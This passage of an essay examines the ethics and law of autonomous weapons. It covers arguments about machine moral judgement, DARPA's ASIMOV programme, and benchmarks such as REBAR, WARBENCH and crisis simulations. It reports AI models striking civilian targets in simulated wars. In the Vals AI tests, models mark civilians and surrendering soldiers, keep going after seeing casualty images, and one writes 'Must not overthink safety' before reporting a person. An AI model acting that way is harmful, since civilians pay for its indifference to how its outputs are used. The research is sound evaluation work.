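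Amichai Cohen, a law professor who commented on the study, would rather examine what an army does before an attack to reduce harm and how it investigates afterwards, which would be easier to check than a number. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up article on the experiment, questions whether experts can give practical guidance and proposes understanding proportionality through virtue ethics. This is close to McDowell's position, in which a good officer's judgement replaces a formula. But an officer who would stop at 30 deaths and one who would accept 200 may both be conscientious, and an appeal to virtue doesn't settle which to follow.

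### A choice no program can always get right

Computer scientists have offered a different kind of proof that machines can't be fully moral. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, describe a railway engineer who once tried to kill some track workers and claims to have repented. She has written software for a railway switch and hands over the full code. A robot has to decide whether to release her. It should free her if the software would never send a train towards workers on a closed track, and keep her in custody if some input would make it do so. The robot has all the information that determines the right answer, but Englert and colleagues prove that no program can give the right answer for every possible piece of switch software.

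The proof depends on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to the result that no program can solve it for every case. If a perfect checker existed, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program, which takes another program's code as input and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if it ran on its own code. The contrary program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no.

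Given its own code as input, the contrary program runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

The engineer could end any program with a line that sends a train towards the workers. The train would then go the wrong way only if the rest of the program stopped. A robot that could always identify dangerous switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A promise from the engineer that her software always finishes quickly wouldn't help the robot. The software could run a hidden program for as many steps as the length of its input, and misdirect the train only if the hidden program had stopped by then. Each run would be short, but the robot would have to consider infinitely many inputs.

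The proof is correct, but it rules out only a robot that is right about every possible program. A robot could still check many programs correctly and detain anyone whose software it couldn't prove safe. It would detain some honest engineers but never release a dangerous one. The proof also concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory.

It is also unclear whether people would do better. Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about a human guard. If a computer could in principle simulate a person's reasoning, the same limit applies to people. If it couldn't, someone would still have to show that people can solve cases that programs can't. People took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, and so to establish that a short program that searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one would run forever.

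The result has a more practical use in checking weapons. It means no general test can determine, for every weapon's software, whether it would ever fire at a civilian. A defence ministry could respond by buying only software simple enough to verify, as British researchers verified their aircraft program. That would favour something like Arkin's governor over a large trained network.

### The soldier who feels nothing

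The second argument of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser grants the machine perfect behaviour. It also has three steps:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. A machine can't act for reasons.
3. So a machine must not make those decisions.

Just war theory requires a government to have a right intention as well as a just cause. Purves and his co-authors begin by extending the requirement of right intention to soldiers. They have some support in the tradition, since Augustine and Aquinas both cared about a soldier's state of mind. They also use an everyday example to argue that motive changes the kind of act a person performs. Someone who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, while someone who gives her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous acts spitefully.

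For the second step, they argue that acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. A machine may do what there is good reason to do, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating when people are cold, but it doesn't act for that reason.

They then compare the machine with two soldiers in a just war, both of whom obey every rule on distinction and proportionality. One is a racist who has always wanted to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity and is glad of a legal opportunity. The other is a sociopath, a case Dombrovszki (2021) discusses at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he never sees the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. He kills scores of enemy soldiers efficiently. Most people would find something wrong with sending either man to war.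 The machine resembles the sociopath because it has neither good nor bad motives.

Another possible source of the discomfort is the danger such men pose in real life. A man who longs to kill an ethnic group is likely to shoot prisoners when nobody is watching, and a man who feels nothing about harm may obey an order to massacre a village. The example stipulates that they never would, but readers may be unable to ignore the danger. If that is what bothers them, their reaction is a reason to test a weapon's behaviour, not to require it to have motives.

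Dombrovszki objects that right intention is required of political and military leaders, and that in a chain of command it may be enough for commanders to give orders with the right intention. He adds that armies want machines without moral feelings because such machines follow directions precisely. This makes the resemblance to the sociopath deliberate but not acceptable, since an army might want sociopaths for the same reason.

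He also questions whether the argument exempts driverless cars. Purves and his co-authors reply that cars exist for peaceful purposes and seldom face life-and-death choices. Dombrovszki answers that a just war permits killing enemy combatants, so the comparison should count only accidental civilian deaths, where he sees little difference between cars and weapons. But the right-reasons argument applies to permitted killings too, since the sociopath kills only lawful targets.

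A more serious problem is that a machine can't act for wrong reasons either. Purves and Jenkins concede this in their later article with Michael Skerker, and Skerker and colleagues say that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, the concern about motives would count in favour of machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* makes a similar comparison with real troops rather than ideal ones. Nobody knows what share of soldiers kill for good reasons. Orwell went to Spain to shoot fascists because he believed in the cause, but many soldiers probably fire because a friend is in danger or a sergeant has told them to.

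The argument also has an odd consequence for landmines. A mine that could tell soldiers from children would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons, so it would face an objection that an ordinary mine doesn't. Purves and his co-authors accept this, but think the lives such a mine would save could outweigh the objection. They don't propose an absolute ban, because a weapon that was much better than soldiers at sparing civilians might still be worth using, even though the lack of right reasons always counts against it.

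In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow grants that the case for letting machines choose targets in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. He still thinks there is something wrong with letting them do so, because killing justly requires the attacker to acknowledge the enemy as a person, and a machine can't. Skerker and colleagues answer that a weapon that avoided civilians altogether might show more respect than ordinary warfare does. This answer is convincing for civilians, but Sparrow's objection also applies to the soldiers the weapon kills.

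### Compared with real soldiers

Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and fear, and reliably does what he has decided to do. He cites decades of psychological research on biases, stress and physical limits, all of which get worse in danger. He quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator, who wanted a human being to "decide afresh" each time force might be necessary. But a frightened and exhausted person who does this may still decide badly, as Ramos did in Khost.

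In Heller's view, people make the decision when they set a weapon's targeting rules. This also answers the right-reasons argument, since those people can have good reasons. But it makes McDowell's problem harder, because he expected rules written in advance to fail. A commander on the spot can at least notice that a rule has produced an absurd result. Heller would have people certify a weapon before use instead of controlling each attack, but the certifiers would need a standard for proportionality, and experts on the law and ethics of war disagree by a factor of ten about what is proportionate.

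Arkin argues that a robot need only behave better than the average soldier. This is a good reply to the objection that coded rules will sometimes fail, but it needs a measure of "better", and *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises the assumption that reliability is a simple quantity. A machine that misidentifies fewer people overall might still misidentify children far more often. A software fault could also appear in a thousand drones on the same day, while one soldier's bad judgement affects one patrol. And the average soldier may not be the right comparison if the alternative is what Ramos wanted, a well-trained soldier with software that flags contradictions.

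Other critics dispute that removing emotion removes the cause of atrocities. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) argues that atrocities generally come from systems, not from individual soldiers' personalities, and that autonomous weapons would extend what bad leaders can do. Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) points out that systematic killing has accompanied some of the darkest episodes in history, so dispassion is not in itself a safeguard. These critics are right about the worst crimes, which governments organise. Their argument applies less well to a soldier who shoots a family in a rage after losing a friend, and using a machine in that soldier's place might well prevent those deaths.

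### Giving machines good habits

The philosopher Don Howard accepts Arkin's comparative standard but thinks that written rules can't cover every situation in battle. His *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022) defends an alternative that, like the hybrid Lin and colleagues preferred, combines fixed rules with habits that a network would learn through training. The shorter *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* summarises this alternative. Howard answers McDowell's objection with the kind of learning that Purves and his co-authors leave out.

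Arkin rejects the idea because nobody could reliably predict what such a machine would do or reconstruct why it did it. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that the justifications they give are mostly rationalisations after the event, so he sees no reason to demand more from robots. But armies don't rely only on people's explanations. They watch recruits for months, promote them slowly and move them if they seem dangerous. And if a machine's explanation were only a rationalisation, it wouldn't help an engineer find the fault that led to a death.

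Howard also welcomes moral differences among robots, because people learn from one another's differences. For weapons, he thinks international law and just war theory provide enough consensus to train on. They do provide consensus on principles, but Statman's experts shared those principles and still disagreed about the headquarters. Moral differences among weapons would also be a problem for a commander who needs to know what the drone above the clinic will do.

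Only tests of trained models can show whether habits learned from examples would carry over to a case like the girl with the goats. Even a perfect result wouldn't satisfy Purves and his co-authors, because they would still see a machine with reliable habits and no understanding as like the sociopath in their argument.

### Which objections reach the law?

The right-reasons argument applies mainly to just war theory. Under the law of war, a soldier's reason for firing at a lawful target generally does not matter, so a shot fired out of hatred can be as lawful as one fired to save a friend. Someone who requires only that a weapon follow the law can set the argument aside. Someone who uses just war theory to write or check the weapon's rules can also set it aside, because then the people writing and checking the rules are the ones who need the right reasons.

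The argument that moral judgement can't be fully codified applies to the law of war as much as to just war theory. "Excessive" and "feasible" are legal terms, and lawyers have no more complete a set of rules for applying them than philosophers do. Replacing the theory with the law therefore doesn't solve the problem. Rules of engagement can sometimes avoid it. For example, choosing a 200-metre limit around a clinic takes moral judgement, but applying it doesn't.

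The computability argument applies to any instruction that a machine must never get wrong, whether it comes from morality, law or a company's rules. The law of war mostly doesn't require such perfection. Attackers must take feasible precautions, and the legality of an attack depends on the harm they expected, so a weapon could comply without solving the halting problem.

People disagree about proportionality in both law and moral theory, but only the law has a way to deal with the disagreement. A state can set a limit on civilian deaths as policy, as the United States did with its cut-off values and as Arkin's governor requires, without first proving that the number is morally correct. Some conscientious officers would accept a limit of 30, and others would accept 200. A weapon could easily apply either limit, but choosing 200 could mean 170 more civilian deaths in a single attack.

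## Can trained models and tests supply the missing judgement?

Designers who can't write a rule for "excessive" harm can instead train a model on examples and test how it behaves. Arkin's group could read the governor's rules and see why it blocked the attack on the funeral. Nobody can read a trained network that way, because what it has learned is spread across millions or billions of numbers. Its buyers have to rely on tests, and whoever writes a test has to decide which answers are right.

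Most of the recent tests use language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and reply in text. Their training text almost certainly includes treaties, field manuals, soldiers' memoirs and the arguments of Walzer and McMahan, so they have far more to draw on than a table of prohibitions. Armed forces mainly want them for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, an American project in which language models draft plans and orders for headquarters staff. Testing such a model's advice can show whether training has given a machine some of the judgement that its designers couldn't write down, but not how a fielded weapon would behave, because a model that advises a staff officer isn't an autonomous weapon.

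### DARPA's attempt to measure ethics

The most ambitious plan for testing weapons themselves is ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December 2024, with six companies and the University of New South Wales in Australia. The contractors are to find ways to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a particular system is to handle it. The programme does not involve building weapons. Engineers have rated new technology on a scale of readiness levels since the 1970s, and DARPA wants something similar for the ethics of autonomous weapons.

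The contractors measure systems against "military operational values", which DARPA defines as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel on operations. This definition describes what soldiers value, not what they ought to value. Following the commander's intent is a key part of these values. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), limits the standard to doctrine, international humanitarian law, rules of engagement and ethical standards "that can be enumerated". It organises the work under the Pentagon's five principles for AI, and lists jus in bello, jus ad bellum and the fairness of training data among the other concerns for bidders to consider.

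McDowell would object to the word "enumerated", since he thinks nobody can list everything a good judge responds to. Commander's intent is more flexible than a list. A weapon that could infer that the patrol was there to reassure the town might well hold fire on the mortar team beside the clinic. But a weapon that closely follows its commander's purposes is only as good as those purposes. DARPA planned harder scenarios for the second phase, including orders that raise dilemmas under humanitarian law.

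DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks. A benchmark should be able to score 80% of scenarios by the end of the first phase and 95% by the end of the second, and its "repeatability" should rise from 68% to 95%. DARPA defines repeatability as how often the benchmark gives the correct level, but in its worked example, repeatability is how many of 50 similar scenarios get the same score. A benchmark that rated every scenario as easy would be perfectly repeatable in the second sense. To measure repeatability in the first sense, someone must already know how ethically difficult each scenario is.

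T. J. Klausutis, the programme's manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Each phase was to last 12 months, so if work began when DARPA announced the contracts, the second phase would finish around the end of 2026. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, gives aims and definitions but no results.

Some contractors have described their work. 24/7 Space News reports that CoVar plans to represent scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts, and to calculate "ethical challenge ratings" from them. Duality AI will supply the simulator, according to Military Embedded Systems. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports that Arizona State University shares its contract with the University of New South Wales (UNSW). UNSW has published a way of weighting ethical considerations.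 Kitware has shown the most work publicly, with a working benchmark and a test of a simulated drone.

### A drone that knew who the civilians were

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes Kitware's DARPA-funded benchmark. It breaks the Pentagon's five principles down into 135 things a simulation can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle.

Each one has a difficulty rating of up to 100 that depends on the conditions. In their example of recognising vehicles, the conditions are the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. Each condition has a value, and the rating is the lowest of the four. A flight at 3,000 metres, five hours from noon, in light fog and lighter rain gets a 20, because the value for rain is only 20. This stops a drone from getting a high rating in mostly easy conditions. But a flight in the thickest fog, at the greatest height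 and far from noon, also gets only 10 if it isn't raining.

Rain and fog make a vehicle hard to see, but deciding whether to attack the mortar team beside the clinic would be difficult even in plain view on a clear morning. REBAR can also vary the number of civilians and how close they are, and those variables better reflect why that decision is difficult.

Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar and reported them. Across 215 configurations, it was good at recognising enemies and bystanders and usually accomplished its mission. But it was bad at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy conditions, and they concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be. The drone could identify civilians, but their presence had too little effect on what it marked. A buyer who looked only at recognition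 and mission success would have missed this problem.

The test is stricter than the law in one respect, since the law permits some attacks that endanger civilians. A drone could pass the test by never marking anything near a bystander, so passing would not show how it weighs harm against military advantage.

REBAR's scoring could also hide a failure. The score for a group of tasks is the difficulty of the easiest task the drone passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of tasks it passed. Diller and colleagues illustrate this with two runs, simplified here.

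| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task with difficulty 30 | Passed | Failed |
| Task with difficulty 50 | Passed | Passed |
| Task with difficulty 80 | Passed | Passed |
| Score | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | 67% |

The drone's score rose from 30 to 50 because it failed the easiest task. The confidence figure falls, but it weights all tasks equally, so marking a target beside a school might lower it no more than overlooking a parked truck.

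### Letting a simulation set the weights

A commander comparing two plans might have a computer simulate each one thousands of times, too many for a person to weigh civilian harm against the risk to troops in every run. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose that people design the measures beforehand and choose among the best options afterwards, while software sets the weights in between.

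The software bases the weights on variance, which measures how much an attribute's score changes from one simulated situation to another. Akay and colleagues reason that an attribute is more informative if its variance differs between courses of action. Their simplest method has three steps:

1. For each attribute, divide its variance under each course of action by the total of its variances under all of them. Call each share p.
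2. Calculate the attribute's entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. With two courses of action, entropy is 1 if the shares are equal and 0 if one share is everything.
3. Divide each attribute's entropy by the total for all attributes to get its weight.

Suppose the patrol near the clinic can either shell the mortar team or send a squad, and the simulation scores each option from 0 to 1 on two attributes. The variances in this example are invented.

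| | Risk to troops | Harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Variance if the patrol shells the team | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Variance if it sends a squad | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Shares | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.47 |
| Weight | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Risk to troops gets about two-thirds of the weight, although its variance is the same for both options. This contradicts Akay and colleagues' own principle that an attribute "should not be weighted high if it has similar variance" across courses of action. The formula does the opposite because entropy is highest when the shares are equal. Using one minus the entropy, as many entropy methods do, would correct the direction, but here it would put all the weight on harm to civilians and none on the patrol's safety.

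Variance is also a poor guide to moral importance. If shelling killed about ten patients in every simulated situation and the squad killed none, the number of deaths would hardly vary under either option. By the method's reasoning, civilian deaths would then deserve little weight, although they would be the best reason to send the squad. Akay and colleagues give a similar example, saying that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. But high casualties in every scenario would be a strong reason to call off the attack. Giving them less weight might be reasonable if the commander could not call it off and had to pick one of the scenarios.

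In a second method, an expert estimates the shares before the simulation runs. An attribute gets more weight the further its simulated share is from the expert's estimate. In Akay and colleagues' example, the two methods lead to different choices about where to use an autonomous weapon. The entropy method gives proportionality a weight of 0.46 and favours the first scenario, where protecting the force matters more. The expert method gives it a weight of 0.93 and favours the second, which is more ethically complex.

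The 0.93 means that the simulation surprised the expert more about proportionality than about protecting the force, not that the expert thought proportionality was important. If the expert had predicted the shares for proportionality exactly, proportionality would have had a weight of zero.

Akay and colleagues assume that acceptable measures of the ethical attributes already exist, and they leave indicators for proportionality to future work. Finding those indicators is the hardest part, given how widely the experts disagreed about the headquarters and the air base. They also suggest that a weapon could use the method on its own to decide whether to fire. Nobody would then be there to notice an odd weight, as a commander might when using the method for planning.

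### Real battles as test questions

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in early 2026 on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. They replaced the names of countries and places with labels such as "Nation A". The scenarios include human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. For each scenario, the model recommended a course of action. Its compliance score is the share of legal constraints that the recommendation respected, and a second score is the share that the model mentioned.

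| Model | Compliance | Constraints identified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 25.4% |

The models that identified more constraints also broke fewer. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because a model failed to identify a rule that applied, which was also the main weakness of coded rules. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of violations, attacks on protected sites for 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19%, restricted weapons for 11% and other violations for 5%. The leading commercial models mostly erred in difficult cases, such as close judgements of proportionality. The three smallest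 models often authorised attacks on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them.

The small models matter because a drone can lose its radio link and may then have to rely on a model it carries. Li and colleagues ran these three on a laptop and compressed them by storing their numbers less precisely. Compliance fell sharply, with Llama 3.2 3B dropping from 31% to 19% under moderate compression and to 7.5% under heavy compression. Its tactical decisions also got worse, so part of the drop may reflect a general loss of ability. Even with heavy compression, the small models finished within five seconds in fewer than 15% of scenarios. The study didn't compress any large models, which compression might degrade less.

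Five of the nine models could reason in writing before answering. Doing so raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, and Claude's rose from 92.0% to 94.5%. Li and colleagues think it helped because the models wrote out the legal constraints before choosing. They suggest telling a model to list three such constraints first, much as a commander using the Sanremo checklist has to stop at each question.

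Conflicting intelligence was a bigger problem. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical information with contradictory reports, the quality of Claude's tactical decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale of 0 to 1. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the others. That is dangerous in a targeting adviser because, under the law, doubt about whether someone is a civilian is a reason not to attack.

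Three experts in military law wrote checklists for marking the answers, and three language models applied them by majority vote. These judges were also among the nine models tested, so each helped to mark its own answers. On a sample of 27 scenarios, five candidate judges agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average when using the checklists, and 71.1% without the checklists. Marking errors may therefore explain small differences near the top of the table, but the gap between the large and small models is much too wide to come from such errors.

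Claude's score of 92% means that its recommendations broke 8% of the legal constraints that applied to them. Li and colleagues compared the models with each other, not with officers given the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether Claude did better than a human officer would. Applying Arkin's standard, that a machine should do better than the average soldier, requires that comparison.

### Fourteen turns of a crisis

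WARBENCH tests models on one recommendation at a time. Drinkall instead had models run a conflict, to see whether their choices changed as it went on. Each simulation had six imaginary countries, all controlled by the same model. On each of 14 turns, every country could take three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, divided equally among military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

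Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. The main measure, the civilian target rate, is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation.

| Model | Civilian target rate | Simulations with at least one civilian strike |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth |

Only the difference between Llama and Gemini in the first column is statistically significant. The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even Llama's rate is less than 1.5% of the possible total. But the menu identified each target, so bad sensors or mistaken identity can't explain any of these strikes. A single coded rule against those five actions would have prevented them all. This supports the hybrid designs that Lin and colleagues preferred.

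Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of deaths, based on three historical strikes of that kind. The idea comes from the American casualty cut-offs. The values range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test made up of separate questions would miss this rise.

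The simulations may exaggerate how aggressive the models are. Drinkall acknowledges that offering a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged violence. The expected death figures are also only rough indicators, since they leave out warnings, the time of day and how crowded a place is.

### Newer models

Much stronger models have appeared since Drinkall's simulations, and some since WARBENCH. The closest test of them is Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), from November. Its researchers asked models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. Most of the drone scenes were artificial. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Many models also marked the school in Minab that an American strike hit in February when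 they were given real satellite images of the area.

In another test, models reported whether people were visible from a drone, and a simulated strike followed each positive report. The models then saw pictures of the casualties, and most continued the task. GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and saw pictures of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. At one point, Kimi wrote in its reasoning that people were lying on the ground, added "Must not overthink safety", and then reported a human below.

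Vals AI did not measure accuracy or compliance with the law of war, so these results can't be compared with WARBENCH scores. It also never asked the models to order a strike. A human lookout who saw people die after each report would probably start asking what the reports were for, though someone could argue that a model answering "is anyone there?" is only a sensor and that the person who connects its answer to a bomb makes the decision. Models have become much more capable since GPT-4o, but that doesn't seem to have automatically given them concern about how their answers are used.

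### Choosing the right answers

A test's standard determines what a high score means. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) takes its standard from official American texts. It tests 21 language models on 519 questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which deals largely with matters such as gifts and conflicts of interest. The models' results varied a lot. Since operational rules of engagement are usually secret, a public test can cover only the published ones.

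| Test | Where the right answers come from | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| REBAR | The Pentagon's AI principles, as its designers broke them down | The system does what the designers listed, in simulation |
| WARBENCH | Three legal experts' checklists | The model's advice fits those experts' reading of the law |
| *ARMOR 2025* | American law, orders and ethics regulations | The model can apply official American rules to written questions |
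| Drinkall's civilian target rate | The rule of distinction | The model avoids targets that are plainly civilian |

None of these tests takes its right answers from just war theory, though all share some content with it through the law. In clear cases, such as bombing a refugee camp to kill the people in it, it hardly matters where the right answer comes from.

The source matters much more for proportionality. Disproportionate force was the largest category of violations in WARBENCH, so the disagreement among experts that Statman and colleagues found could affect the scores. Three other lawyers might have written checklists that classified some of those violations as lawful attacks. A model trained to do well on the test would learn the judgement of the original three lawyers, which may be good, but the model would appear to be obeying the law itself.

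Drinkall avoids part of this problem. The civilian target rate counts every strike on a civilian target as a breach, but the figures for expected deaths have no pass mark, because Drinkall doesn't think strategic decisions usually have one correct answer. Testers could do the same for proportionality by reporting how many civilian deaths a model accepts in a strike on a headquarters or an air base, and leaving the government buying it to decide whether that is too many. The government would then be responsible for a limit that is otherwise hidden in someone's checklist.

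Scharre thinks shooting the girl with the goats would have been lawful but wrong. Testers who agree that a lawful shot can be wrong could add a moral requirement to the marking scheme and state that this requirement goes beyond the law.

Like Arkin's governor, WARBENCH does not take into account which side is in the right, so a model advising an aggressor could get a perfect score. When Li and colleagues removed the countries' names, they also removed much of the information a model would need to tell whether it was advising the aggressor.

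Even if people agree on the right answers, a test covers only a sample of situations. If a model made no mistakes in 136 independent scenarios, its true error rate could still be about 2% in similar situations and much higher in different ones. A 2% error rate might be acceptable for an adviser whose commander checks every recommendation, but a weapon that makes thousands of decisions could make dozens of mistakes.

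Elke Schwarz rejects this whole approach. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she argues that people should ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make instruments of violence legally compliant. She has a point about the effect of good scores. DARPA's call for proposals says that quantitative standards would be critical to wider acceptance of autonomy, so a successful benchmark could help to put more of these weapons into use. But a test can also give a reason not to use a weapon, as Diller and colleagues' test did when their drone kept marking targets beside civilians.

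## Does the law ask the weapon to judge, or the person who uses it?

The law of war applies to people, but WARBENCH scores a model on how many legal constraints its advice respects, as if the law applied to the model. The first 1977 protocol places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and no treaty requires a bomb to tell soldiers from civilians. On this view, an autonomous weapon doesn't have to understand distinction or proportionality, but the person who launches it does, and that person also has to know the weapon well enough to predict what it will do.

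*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) defends this view against critics who think autonomous weapons are unlawful because they can't reliably recognise lawful targets. The philosopher Nathan Wood's argument has six steps:

1. The law of war binds belligerents, not their equipment.
2. An attack is an act of violence, and only an agent can act. An autonomous weapon carries out a process that a person started, much as a guided missile follows its programming.
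3. So the attacker is the person who launches the weapon, and that person has the duty to distinguish military targets from civilian ones.
4. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that nobody can direct at one or whose effects nobody can limit.
5. Whether a launch meets this standard depends on what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly and who is likely to be nearby.
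6. A weapon's limitations therefore restrict where people may use it. They don't make it unlawful everywhere.

Wood thinks the recognition a machine needs is often simpler than critics suppose. The law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so a weapon only has to recognise raised hands or a white flag. Where fighters dress like civilians, a cautious program could hold fire until someone uses a weapon, and treat suspected lookouts as civilians until the evidence is conclusive. That program would probably have spared the girl with the goats, unless its designers counted a radio signal as conclusive evidence.

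The law also judges attackers on the information reasonably available when they decided. Wood infers that a pilot need not recognise a wounded man whom an infantryman at close range would have to spare. On its own, this standard would reward armies for buying weapons with poor sensors. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets works against that incentive, but what is feasible depends partly on what the army chose to buy.

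### The cleaner with the mop

Wood tests the argument on a hypothetical attack on an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as secretaries and cleaners, usually work there, and an office building is next door. He stipulates that proportionality would permit up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

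Wood concludes that the attacker must use the drone, because the duty of precaution requires the less harmful means. An obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood answers that the attacker is aiming at the command centre in both cases, and that a bomb can't distinguish between people at all.

He is persuasive about which weapon a decent attacker would choose, provided that killing the staff is worth about as much as destroying the building. His legal point is less secure because it depends on what counts as the attack. If the attack is the whole operation against the command centre, the cleaner is a bystander. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) instead treats each selection and engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack, which begins when someone activates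 the weapon. The cleaner would then be the object of an attack. The ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ.

Wood's reading also becomes harder to accept as the objective gets larger. A command centre is one building, but a commander might send the same drone to clear a district and describe every mistaken shooting as incidental to that objective. Treaty law already forbids bombarding separate military objectives in a town as if they were one, and a similar limit would be sensible here.

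### Thirty minutes over two radars

Suppose a commander wants to destroy two air defence radars before his aircraft pass. He has a loitering weapon, which circles until its sensor detects a target and then dives at it. He restricts it to attacking sources of one type of radar signal, within a square ten kilometres on each side, for thirty minutes.

The limit on targets largely settles the question of distinction, because an air defence radar is military by nature and won't become a civilian object during the flight. But Wood warns that missiles that home in on radar signals can strike civilian radar stations, so the commander has to check whether an airport or harbour in the square uses a similar signal. The limit on area lets his staff find out who lives or works near each radar. The limit on time makes it likely that their information will still be correct when the weapon strikes.

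He also needs to know what the weapon does if a radar switches off, if jamming pushes it outside the square, or if time runs out. Then he can weigh the expected harm against the advantage, as he would for an artillery shell. The weapon only has to recognise a signal, stay inside the square and stop on time.

Wood would accept this mission, and the ICRC probably would too if no civilians were present and someone could intervene. According to the ICRC, militaries already use autonomous weapons mainly this way, against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians.

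The commander's knowledge goes out of date faster if he relaxes the limits. To take an invented rate, suppose something relevant changes at each radar site once every ten hours on average, such as a civilian repair crew arriving or a family taking shelter there. If changes happen independently, the expected number of changes, n, is the number of sites times the hours divided by ten, and the chance of at least one change is 1 − e⁻ⁿ.

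| Mission | Radar sites | Duration | Expected changes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original order | 2 | 30 minutes | 0.1 | 10% |
| Ten times the area | 20 | 30 minutes | 1 | 63% |
| The original area for a day | 2 | 24 hours | 4.8 | 99% |
| Ten times the area for a day | 20 | 24 hours | 48 | Almost 100% |

Under the original order, there is a 90% chance that nothing has changed since the commander approved the attack. If he lets the weapon search for a day, it will almost certainly encounter a situation that he never assessed. Unless it then recognises the family and holds fire, it will strike without anyone having judged whether their deaths would be excessive.

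### When judgement moves into the machine

A commander can allow for some changes in advance. The ICRC says users must assess every strike the weapon might make, over its whole area and period of operation, and account for changes they could reasonably foresee. It thinks they can do this only under strict limits.

Radars are easy to assess as targets beforehand, but a farmhouse is a military objective only while the enemy uses it or plans to use it for military purposes. People's status can change even faster. A soldier may surrender or fall wounded a second before the weapon fires, and a civilian lookout regains protection after she stops taking part in the fighting.

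This is consistent with Wood's argument, since he says that some launches would be unlawful for exactly these reasons. But it limits how much his argument helps designers. In the radar case, the commander supplies nearly all the judgement. A commander who sends a weapon to find fighters in a town is still the attacker in law, but whether the launch is lawful depends on how well the weapon classifies people he has never seen. The designers still have to settle the same disputed questions about lookouts and children. If they can't, fewer missions will be lawful.

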